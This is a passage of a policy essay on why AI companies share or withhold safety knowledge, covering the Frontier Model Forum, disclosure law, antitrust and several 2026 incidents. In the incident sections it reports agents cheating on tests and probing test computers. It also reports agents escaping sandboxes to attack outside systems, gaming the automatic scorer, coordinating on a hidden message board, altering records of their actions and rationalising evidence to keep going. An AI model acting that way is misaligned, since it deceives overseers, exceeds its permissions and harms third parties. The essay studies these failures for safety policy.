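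Kouremetis has published the results of telling agents not to cheat. Stronger instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and instructions made four models cheat more. Some models also switched from searching the web to probing the test's own computers. Anyone can copy an instruction in a minute, so it gives no company a lasting advantage.

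**The training recipe** is what the company would most want to keep secret. It might include the situations in which agents tend to cheat, how the company detects cheating during training and the size of the penalty. It might also include the fixes that stop agents from becoming too cautious or learning to hide what they do. A rival with the recipe could lower its own agents' rate of cheating without repeating all the failed attempts. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI achieved its low rates, but if instructions alone were enough, more companies would presumably have matched them.

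The company may decide differently if it can separate these parts. In the earlier illustration, sharing a complete safety method was worth $100 million to the company but cost it $300 million in profit, so it would share nothing if it had to share everything or nothing.

Now suppose that the rival could achieve half of the safety gain by itself if it knew the failure, the test and the rate, and that sharing them would cost the company no sales. The company would gain $50 million by sharing them and keeping the recipe secret. On the earlier figures, the other half of the safety gain would be worth $500 million to everyone together, but sharing the recipe would make commercial sense for the company only if somebody paid it at least $250 million.

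## What do AI companies share today, and what do they hold back?

AI companies mostly share warnings about attackers, accounts of incidents and test results more readily than the training methods that improve their products, as we would expect if they follow their commercial interests. But some have kept quiet about incidents from which a rival would have learned almost nothing about building a better model.

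### What the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange

The main private channel is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies support. Meserole (2026), its executive director, named six members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all the member companies signed an agreement to share three kinds of information. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes them as:

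- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and ways to corrupt a model's training data
- threats, such as who is trying to steal or manipulate models, and how
- capabilities of concern, such as help with weapons, hacking and the ability to act autonomously.

Sharing is voluntary, only members receive the information, and the agreement covers only major risks to national security and public safety. Methods for training safer models aren't on the list. *On closed-door AI safety research* (2025), an essay about unpublished safety work, welcomes that autonomy is included but notes that members don't appear to have promised to share techniques for dealing with it. Outsiders can't check whether they have, because the full agreement isn't public.

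In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged information about security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". The protocols might include some ways of making models safer, but the update doesn't describe them or say how much anyone shared. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for questions about biology and hacking that people could ask for good or bad purposes. It plans to try sharing with non-member companies.

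One reader of the essay pointed out that some industry bodies are powerful and independent, while others are an easy way to get good publicity. He wanted to know the Forum's budget, how many people work for it and who they answer to. Outsiders know a good deal about how INPO inspects and grades nuclear plants, but much less about what happens inside the Forum.

Companies also publish some of what they learn about attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted over about eight months, including fraud, surveillance and hacking. Anthropic shared some of its intelligence on these operations with authorities and other companies.

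### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published the results in August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did as well as Anthropic's models or better. OpenAI found that Claude models made fewer false claims in one test of factual accuracy because they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions.

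Each company got an outside assessment of its models without explaining how it had trained them. The models were already on sale, so testing them gave a rival little it couldn't have bought. Access still had some competitive value. That same August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, saying OpenAI's staff had broken terms that barred using it to build a competing product. It said OpenAI could still have access for benchmarking and safety tests.

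Rivals have also written safety papers together. In a July 2025 paper, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations warned that developers might lose the ability to monitor models by reading their written reasoning. Some kinds of training could teach a model to hide what it is doing, so the researchers asked developers to consider this before changing their training methods. A company can give a rival this advice without revealing how it trains its own models.

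Some evaluation tools are free to everyone. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source program in which one AI model tests another in simulated situations and a third scores the tested model's behaviour. A rival can use Petri to find faults in its own models, but still has to work out how to fix them.

### How four companies reported the same kind of incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. These disclosures are useful to compare because the companies reported similar incidents.

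| Company | When it learned | When it went public | What led to the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 July | 21 July | Its own investigation, after Hugging Face reported an attack |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | 24 July | 30 July | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | August | September | Preparing records for outside investigators |
| Meta | Probably late July | Early August | A news report |
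| Google | Late July | 18 September | A news report |

OpenAI disclosed the attack quickly once it understood what had happened, but it took a long time to understand it. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company didn't know about the breach for about a week. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams had seen agents using the internet without permission in late May, more than a month before the attack.

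OpenAI's disclosure helped a competitor almost immediately. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

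The news then seems to have spread through a shared supplier, Irregular, an outside testing company that had run the tests in which Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models got into real systems. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular about its findings. According to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), Irregular said all the relevant AI companies knew by late July. Nuclear operators that used the same equipment had a similar reason to share information.

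Meta and Google told the public much less. Meta confirmed its incident after The Information, a technology news site, broke the story (Fortune, 2026). Huo (2026) called the company's statement "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. Google's incidents dated from May. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google confirmed them after the Wall Street Journal's story, when most of its competitors had already disclosed theirs.

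Google contacted the three affected organisations. According to the Journal's account, as quoted by Willison (2026), it considered a public announcement unwarranted because its model did no harm and stopped once it had identified the systems as real. That is a reasonable argument about the incidents' severity, but aviation's reporting systems exist largely to collect events in which nobody got hurt. Fear of helping competitors doesn't explain Google's silence well either, because a short account would have revealed little about how to build Gemini, and other companies had already described the same fault at Irregular.

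### What outside investigators added

OpenAI asked METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study what its agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and took no payment.

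Their main contribution was a better explanation of why the agents attacked. In July, OpenAI (2026) had said that the models were trying to get the answers to their test. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that within hours of starting to communicate, agents had found a way to produce the answers. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept their cheating.

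A developer trying to prevent a repeat might concentrate on hiding the answers if it believed the first explanation, but if it believed the second, it might look at what agents do when they can't finish a task honestly and expect to be marked down for cheating.

But OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to examine only the agents' behaviour, mostly over a single week. They left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had spread and whether the planned fixes were adequate. An airline can't limit a government crash investigation in this way. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

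Anthropic's first explanation was also wrong. In July it thought its models had attacked real systems largely because they believed they were in a simulation, and it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* reported experiments in which researchers replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked when given clearer evidence that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It said it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed.

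While collecting records for METR, Anthropic's staff noticed some that the first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's agreement with METR allows eight weeks of investigation, which the two can extend, and lets employees share confidential information.

Both companies published quickly and got the cause partly wrong. The early reports still helped rivals, because Anthropic could start looking for escaped agents without knowing why OpenAI's had escaped. The later reports were more useful for deciding what to fix.

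### What a rival could use

The longer reports contain lessons that any developer could apply. The test that OpenAI's agents were taking had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their secret message board. Other developers can therefore check that their test tasks are possible, and train agents to stop and say so when a task isn't.

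Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives similar advice to the companies that test its models. It recommends that they confirm tasks are solvable, monitor agents in real time, and tell a model not to use the internet instead of saying it has no access. Anthropic gives up little by sharing this advice, and doing so protects the company if its testers also work for other developers.

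Anthropic also reported that in April it paused changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those it was using. To see how much such faults matter, it trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model was willing to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Some of the simulations used details that OpenAI had published, and Anthropic thanked OpenAI for them.

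This knowledge has commercial value, and Anthropic published the general lesson but not its training tasks or the system that checks them. OpenAI likewise said that it was expanding its scoring of how agents complete tasks and that it rewards agents for stopping safely, but it did not publish the scoring models. A rival would know what to build but would have to develop its own tasks, checking system and scoring models.

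The reports also revealed some business information. OpenAI said its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was on hold, and Anthropic said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Competitors would normally have to guess at delays like these. Both companies evidently thought it was worth disclosing them to show how seriously they had responded.

### Safety research that stays inside

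Research that companies never publish is harder to find out about. The best-documented restrictions are those at Google DeepMind, reported by the Financial Times in April 2025. According to one essay's summary of that report, "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. Former staff said the company was especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals', including on safety. These rules applied to research in general, so they don't show how much safety work DeepMind held back.

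OpenAI may have been publishing more of its research on existential risk than of the safety work that most directly improved its products. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work wasn't published. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its research on existential risk was published. Both may be right, because French-Owen was mainly describing work on practical problems such as abuse, self-harm and prompt injection.

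Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects that would have drawn attention to existential risk. Gao acknowledged that he might be unusually good at ignoring such pressure. A former policy researcher said it was much harder to publish work on a problem without offering a solution.

Two Anthropic researchers described their company more favourably. One said in late 2023 that its policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. The other said researchers were generally free to publish but weighed how useful a paper would be against the time it would take. All these accounts come from a few people, most of them anonymous, and some may be out of date.

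### Is it safety hoarding?

The essay uses the term "safety hoarding" for keeping important safety research private for commercial gain. It suggests that a company might do this to be known as the only safe one, to keep a method that makes its models more useful, or to be ready before its rivals if the law becomes stricter. A company might also hide a method it considers too expensive, so that nobody can criticise it for not using it.

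There is good evidence that AI companies use safety as a selling point. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it advertised the model as harder to trick with prompt injection than any other leading model, and published a chart comparing it with rivals. The following month, its president, Daniela Amodei, said that no customer asks for a less safe product, and compared publishing a model's weaknesses to a carmaker publishing crash tests. Customers can now also compare models using Gray Swan's tracker.

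One reader of the essay doubted that reducing catastrophic risk would win customers, because each customer bears only a tiny share of the risk of human extinction and so has little reason to pay more to a company that reduces it. The author replied that the same method often prevents both catastrophes and everyday harm to customers. For example, an AI agent that secretly uses a company's computers for its own purposes is a nuisance to the customer and possibly a sign of something much worse.

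Other explanations are less sinister. We can compare them by asking what each would lead a company to withhold, and from whom.

**Lack of time** would mainly keep small improvements and engineering work from being published, since they take effort to write up and don't make impressive papers. The essay's author thinks ordinary reasons like this probably explain most unpublished safety research. French-Owen's account fits this explanation, since much practical safety work is engineering. But lack of time doesn't explain why a company would make researchers wait six months to publish a finished paper.

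**Embarrassment** would lead a company to hide problems and publish solutions, which matches what the former policy researcher said about OpenAI. Embarrassment and fear of legal liability are the most natural explanations for how little Google and Meta said about their incidents. Openness can bring bad publicity. Another reader complained that newspapers had vilified Claude after Anthropic chose to publish research in which the model blackmailed people.

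The Forum's members exchange jailbreaks in private instead of publishing them because jailbreaks can be misused. The agreement doesn't appear to cover training methods, although members could exchange those privately too if misuse were the only concern.

That leaves **competition** as the most likely reason for withholding new training methods. DeepMind's former staff mentioned it directly, and a third reader of the essay thought companies wouldn't want to publish research on supervising stronger models because it is so useful for capabilities. However, Anthropic has published work on that problem, including the code for its automated researchers, so companies don't always keep such methods secret. Competition probably explains why a small share of safety research goes unpublished, but that share may include some of the most valuable methods.

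### What the law makes companies disclose

California and the European Union require the largest AI developers to disclose safety information, much of it only to officials. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and most leading companies have signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply.

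| | To the public | To the government |
|---|---|---|
| California | A safety framework, and a report on each new model with a summary of its risks | Critical safety incidents, and summaries of the risks from using models inside the company |
| EU | A summary of the content used for training | Serious incidents and, on request, technical documents. Companies that signed the code also submit a safety framework and a report on each of their most powerful models |

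California gives companies 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm. Neither requires a company to explain to competitors how it made a model safer. California also lets companies remove trade secrets from the documents they publish if they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

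The California law might not have covered all of the 2026 incidents. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents, which tried to alter records of their own actions, come closer to meeting this definition than Google's model, which stopped on its own.

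Even when a company reports an incident, its rivals may learn little. Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes sharing between developers from incident reporting, which usually goes one way, from a company to an authority. California exempts its incident reports from public records requests, and from 2027 it will publish only anonymous, combined information about them once a year. In July 2026, a developer that wanted to check its own systems had to rely on OpenAI's public statement.

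There is some pressure for wider disclosure. In an August letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal disclosure requirements for tests of advanced models. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House on 29 September. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for standards on controlling their models.

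Three AI companies are also working together more closely. In September an OpenAI executive said the company had been collaborating on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. They could use it to agree on how to test models and report incidents while keeping their best training methods to themselves.

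## What arrangements let competitors share safety knowledge of commercial value?

AI companies have most reason to guard safety knowledge that would improve a rival's product, such as a training method that stops agents from cheating. In the earlier illustration, a company that gave such a method away would gain $100 million from the lower risk of an accident at its rival but lose $300 million in profit. To get the company to share the method, an arrangement has to reduce the loss, increase the gain, or take the decision away from the company.

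### Sharing through an intermediary

A trusted intermediary collects sensitive information from competitors and passes on only what they have agreed to share, as MITRE does for airlines and carmakers. It removes names to protect companies that report failures from bad publicity. Removing names works less well in AI because there are so few leading companies. A Frontier Model Forum member that read an anonymous report about a thousand escaped agents could probably guess whose they were. A training method is also just as useful to a rival when the company that developed it isn't named.

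An intermediary helps more when companies only need to check whether they have seen the same thing. In a distillation attack, somebody sends a model huge numbers of prompts and trains a copy on its answers. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) lists information that companies could pool to catch attackers, including hashed prompts. Hashing turns a prompt into a code, and the same prompt always gives the same code. Two companies could compare codes to discover that one attacker was targeting them both, without showing each other their customers' prompts.

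METR's proposal for logging and investigating incidents would give the AI industry part of aviation's reporting system. But without the legal protection that pilots get, AI engineers might report little for fear that their employer or a regulator would punish them.

### Releasing less, or releasing later

Companies can share safety knowledge in tiers, releasing the facts that others need and keeping the design private, as in the example of agents that cheat. But tiers fail when the facts that others need are also the commercially valuable ones, as with the near misses of self-driving cars.

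Delaying publication lets the company profit from a method first. Whether the delay makes sharing worthwhile depends on how quickly the commercial advantage fades. Suppose the $300 million loss and the $100 million safety gain would both build up evenly over two years. Publishing after one year halves both, so the company still loses three times what it gains. But if $280 million of the loss would fall in the first year, publishing after that year would cost the company only $20 million and bring it a safety gain of $50 million. In either case, the rival would release models without the method for a year.

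### Selling a method or opening a patent

The company could also sell the method. In the illustration, the rival gains $300 million in profit and $100 million from being less likely to have an accident itself, for a total of $400 million. The company loses $200 million overall by sharing, so any price between $200 million and $400 million leaves both better off. But the rival can't judge what the method is worth until it has seen it, and then it no longer needs to pay.

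Patents are meant to let a company publish an invention and still stop others from using it. Volvo could see whether another carmaker had copied its patented seat belt, but an AI company would struggle to prove that a rival had used its patented training method, because AI companies train their models in private. Opening a patent to everyone, as Volvo did, gives rivals permission to use a method but not the practical experience to make it work. It also brings in no money, so the company has to benefit in some other way.

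Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks recruitment can supply that benefit. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he asks new employees who joined because of a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, but the evidence is his own recollection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic.

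### Putting evaluators inside companies

Nuclear utilities open their plants to each other through INPO, but an AI company is very unlikely to open its training system to a rival's engineers. Amodei's proposal therefore relies on outsiders who don't compete with the company.

In September 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading AI company give a team from an organisation such as METR ongoing access like an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. He compared them to government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to the arrangement without waiting for its rivals, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the access is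 permanent.

By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei wanted the law to require them. His four other principles for legislation were risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing AI development more generally.

Embedded evaluators could help when two companies don't trust each other to share, because an evaluator with access to both could confirm that each had handed over what it promised. But Amodei mainly wants evaluators to verify what companies do, not to carry methods between them. An evaluator who had promised confidentiality couldn't tell one company how another had fixed a problem, and companies would show evaluators less if they feared their methods would reach competitors.

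Inspectors also need some power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposal to require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement's effect would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to meet its deadlines.

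The standards body that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are planning could do for AI roughly what the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) does for nuclear power, if it inspected and graded its members. But it would lack the regulatory backing that INPO had at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

### Requiring or rewarding disclosure

A legal duty to disclose removes a company's fear of being the only one to share. In the earlier game, where both companies had a good method, the duty would leave each $200 million better off. But if only one company had a good method, the duty would cost that company $200 million, and it might decide not to pay for developing the next one. Regulators would also have to know the method existed.

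Proposals tend to require developers to disclose information about risks but not training methods. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for example, would require developers to publish regular risk reports and engage an independent evaluator to publish a review of them.

Insurers and customers can reward sharing instead. An AI insurer could offer a discount to companies that share incidents or methods, much as the nuclear insurer does for good INPO grades. A government could buy models only from developers that license their safety methods to others. In the illustration, a contract would have to bring the company more than $200 million in profit to make sharing worthwhile, and only a very large customer could offer such a contract. The customer would also need experts who could tell whether the company had shared its best method or an old one.

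Insurance discounts matter only if companies expect to pay for the harm they cause. Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect companies from liability. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability can't ensure safety by itself.

### When sharing could break antitrust law

Even companies that want to share may worry about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines how the US rules apply to AI companies. The Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output are normally illegal per se, meaning that the court won't consider the companies' reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

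Felstead thinks companies are unlikely to face serious problems if they test each other's models, share incident reports or jointly develop models for safety tests. The risk would be greater if they also exchanged release dates or pricing plans, because this could help them coordinate. Agreeing not to sell their safest models below a certain price would be price fixing, even if they spent the money on safety research.

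A coordinated pause, in which several developers stop work after one of their models shows a dangerous ability, is harder to defend. Felstead considers four versions:

- If each company decides for itself, there is little risk because there is no agreement.
- If the companies sign a contract to pause together, a court may treat it as an illegal restriction of output.
- If each company signs separately with the same auditor and promises to pause when any developer's model fails, the effect may be much the same. But the auditor's independence and objective tests would give the companies an argument for the rule of reason.
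- If the law orders them to pause, they don't violate antitrust law by obeying.

Most sharing of safety knowledge is therefore probably legal, but that may not be certain enough for a company's lawyers. Federal agencies, state governments, competitors and customers can all sue, and private plaintiffs who win can normally collect three times their damages. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

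Chris Meserole, the director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had not discussed how to counter distillation because of antitrust concerns, according to Just Security. Distillation attacks hurt all the members, so this is better evidence of a legal obstacle than their silence about training methods, which they have commercial reasons to keep secret.

### What Felstead would change

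Felstead proposes two changes to legislation and two steps that the agencies could take without Congress.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already requires courts to judge joint research under a contract by the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government can limit damages to the actual harm. Much joint safety testing would probably qualify, but the law does not protect agreements that restrict output. Felstead would add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and allow for outside review.

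Congress could also copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law. He considers this a promising model for AI because dangerous AI failures may also need a quick response.

The agencies could issue new guidelines with an explicit safe harbour for AI safety research. The old guidelines protected some collaborations between companies with a combined market share of 20% or less, which probably wouldn't help the leading AI developers. Companies could also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue, but the department can decline to answer, and it can change its mind later.

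In an updated version of *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) called guidelines the more immediate solution. He was hopeful partly because Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines.

### The 2026 bill and its critics

The two agencies have asked for public comment on new guidelines, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) was among those that urged the agencies to cover AI safety. According to Just Security, the agencies had issued no guidance on AI by August.

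A bill in Congress resembles Felstead's cybersecurity model. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in July. It would let companies share information and help each other with listed dangers, including theft by hostile countries, help with weapons and loss of human control. It would also let them agree to delay or limit AI development if they first notified the Justice Department. Just Security's article was written by supporters of the bill who had helped to develop an earlier version.

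Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that reducing these dangers was their "exclusive purpose", though an insubstantial part of their purpose could be something else. A company that received information would need internal controls to limit other uses of it. These conditions suit a warning about an attacker but are awkward for a method that makes agents both safer and easier to sell. For example, a company that used a rival's method to stop its agents evading human control would also have a more reliable product, and a court might have to decide whether its commercial motive was insubstantial.

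The bill also wouldn't remove the commercial incentive to withhold a method, since a company that would lose $200 million by sharing it would still lose that money. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argued in a statement published by the Office of Senator Banks (2026) that companies would at least "lose the excuse for staying silent".

Critics mostly object to letting companies agree to slow down. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC Chair Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration thinks the companies want protection from competitors.

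Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption for coordinated slowdowns, but many wanted guidance. One warned that companies have a long history of "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. Guidance confirming this would help competitors share incident reports and tests, and Congress could consider slowdowns separately.

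### How carmakers held back pollution controls

Carmakers have twice given examples of what the critics fear. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over pollution controls. The companies had worked together on the problem since 1953, and in 1955 they agreed to share their pollution-control patents royalty-free, which sounds like the openness people want from AI companies.

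The government alleged that the carmakers had also agreed not to compete by announcing or installing a pollution-control device before the others. According to the complaint, they could have fitted all their 1962 models with a device that reduced engine fumes, but agreed to wait until 1963 outside California. In 1964 they allegedly agreed to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models. California then approved devices from independent manufacturers, and the carmakers managed to fit their own controls to the 1966 models.

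The companies settled that autumn without a trial, a fine or an admission of guilt, so no court ruled on the allegations. The settlement banned them from agreeing to hold back pollution controls, ended their patent agreement and required them to license the patents under that agreement to anyone for free. It also restricted their exchange of confidential technical information, which limited some legitimate sharing as well.

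The European case concerned diesel cars that inject a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. Using more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better, but the car then needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, met regularly to discuss the technology. They shared their tank sizes, how far a car could travel between refills and how much AdBlue they expected it to use.

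In July 2021 the European Commission ruled that Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler had formed a cartel. They had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but had assured each other that they would not compete by using that technology to its full potential. The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limiting technical development, without any price fixing.

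The Commission objected to only some of the engineers' joint work. It accepted their collaboration on a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank, quality standards for the liquid and shared software for controlling the dose. These projects helped the technology function without limiting how well any company cleaned its exhaust.

### Sharing what is known and agreeing not to do better

When companies share safety knowledge, they all get a better starting point, and each remains free to improve on it. They lose that freedom if they agree not to do better, even if they describe the agreement as cooperation on safety. For example, if AI companies shared a method that cut cheating by agents to 1%, any of them could still try to reach 0.1% and advertise the result. If they agreed that 1% was good enough, or that nobody would publish a lower rate, the company closest to 0.1% would have less reason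 to continue. A joint safety standard should therefore set a minimum that any member can exceed without asking the others.
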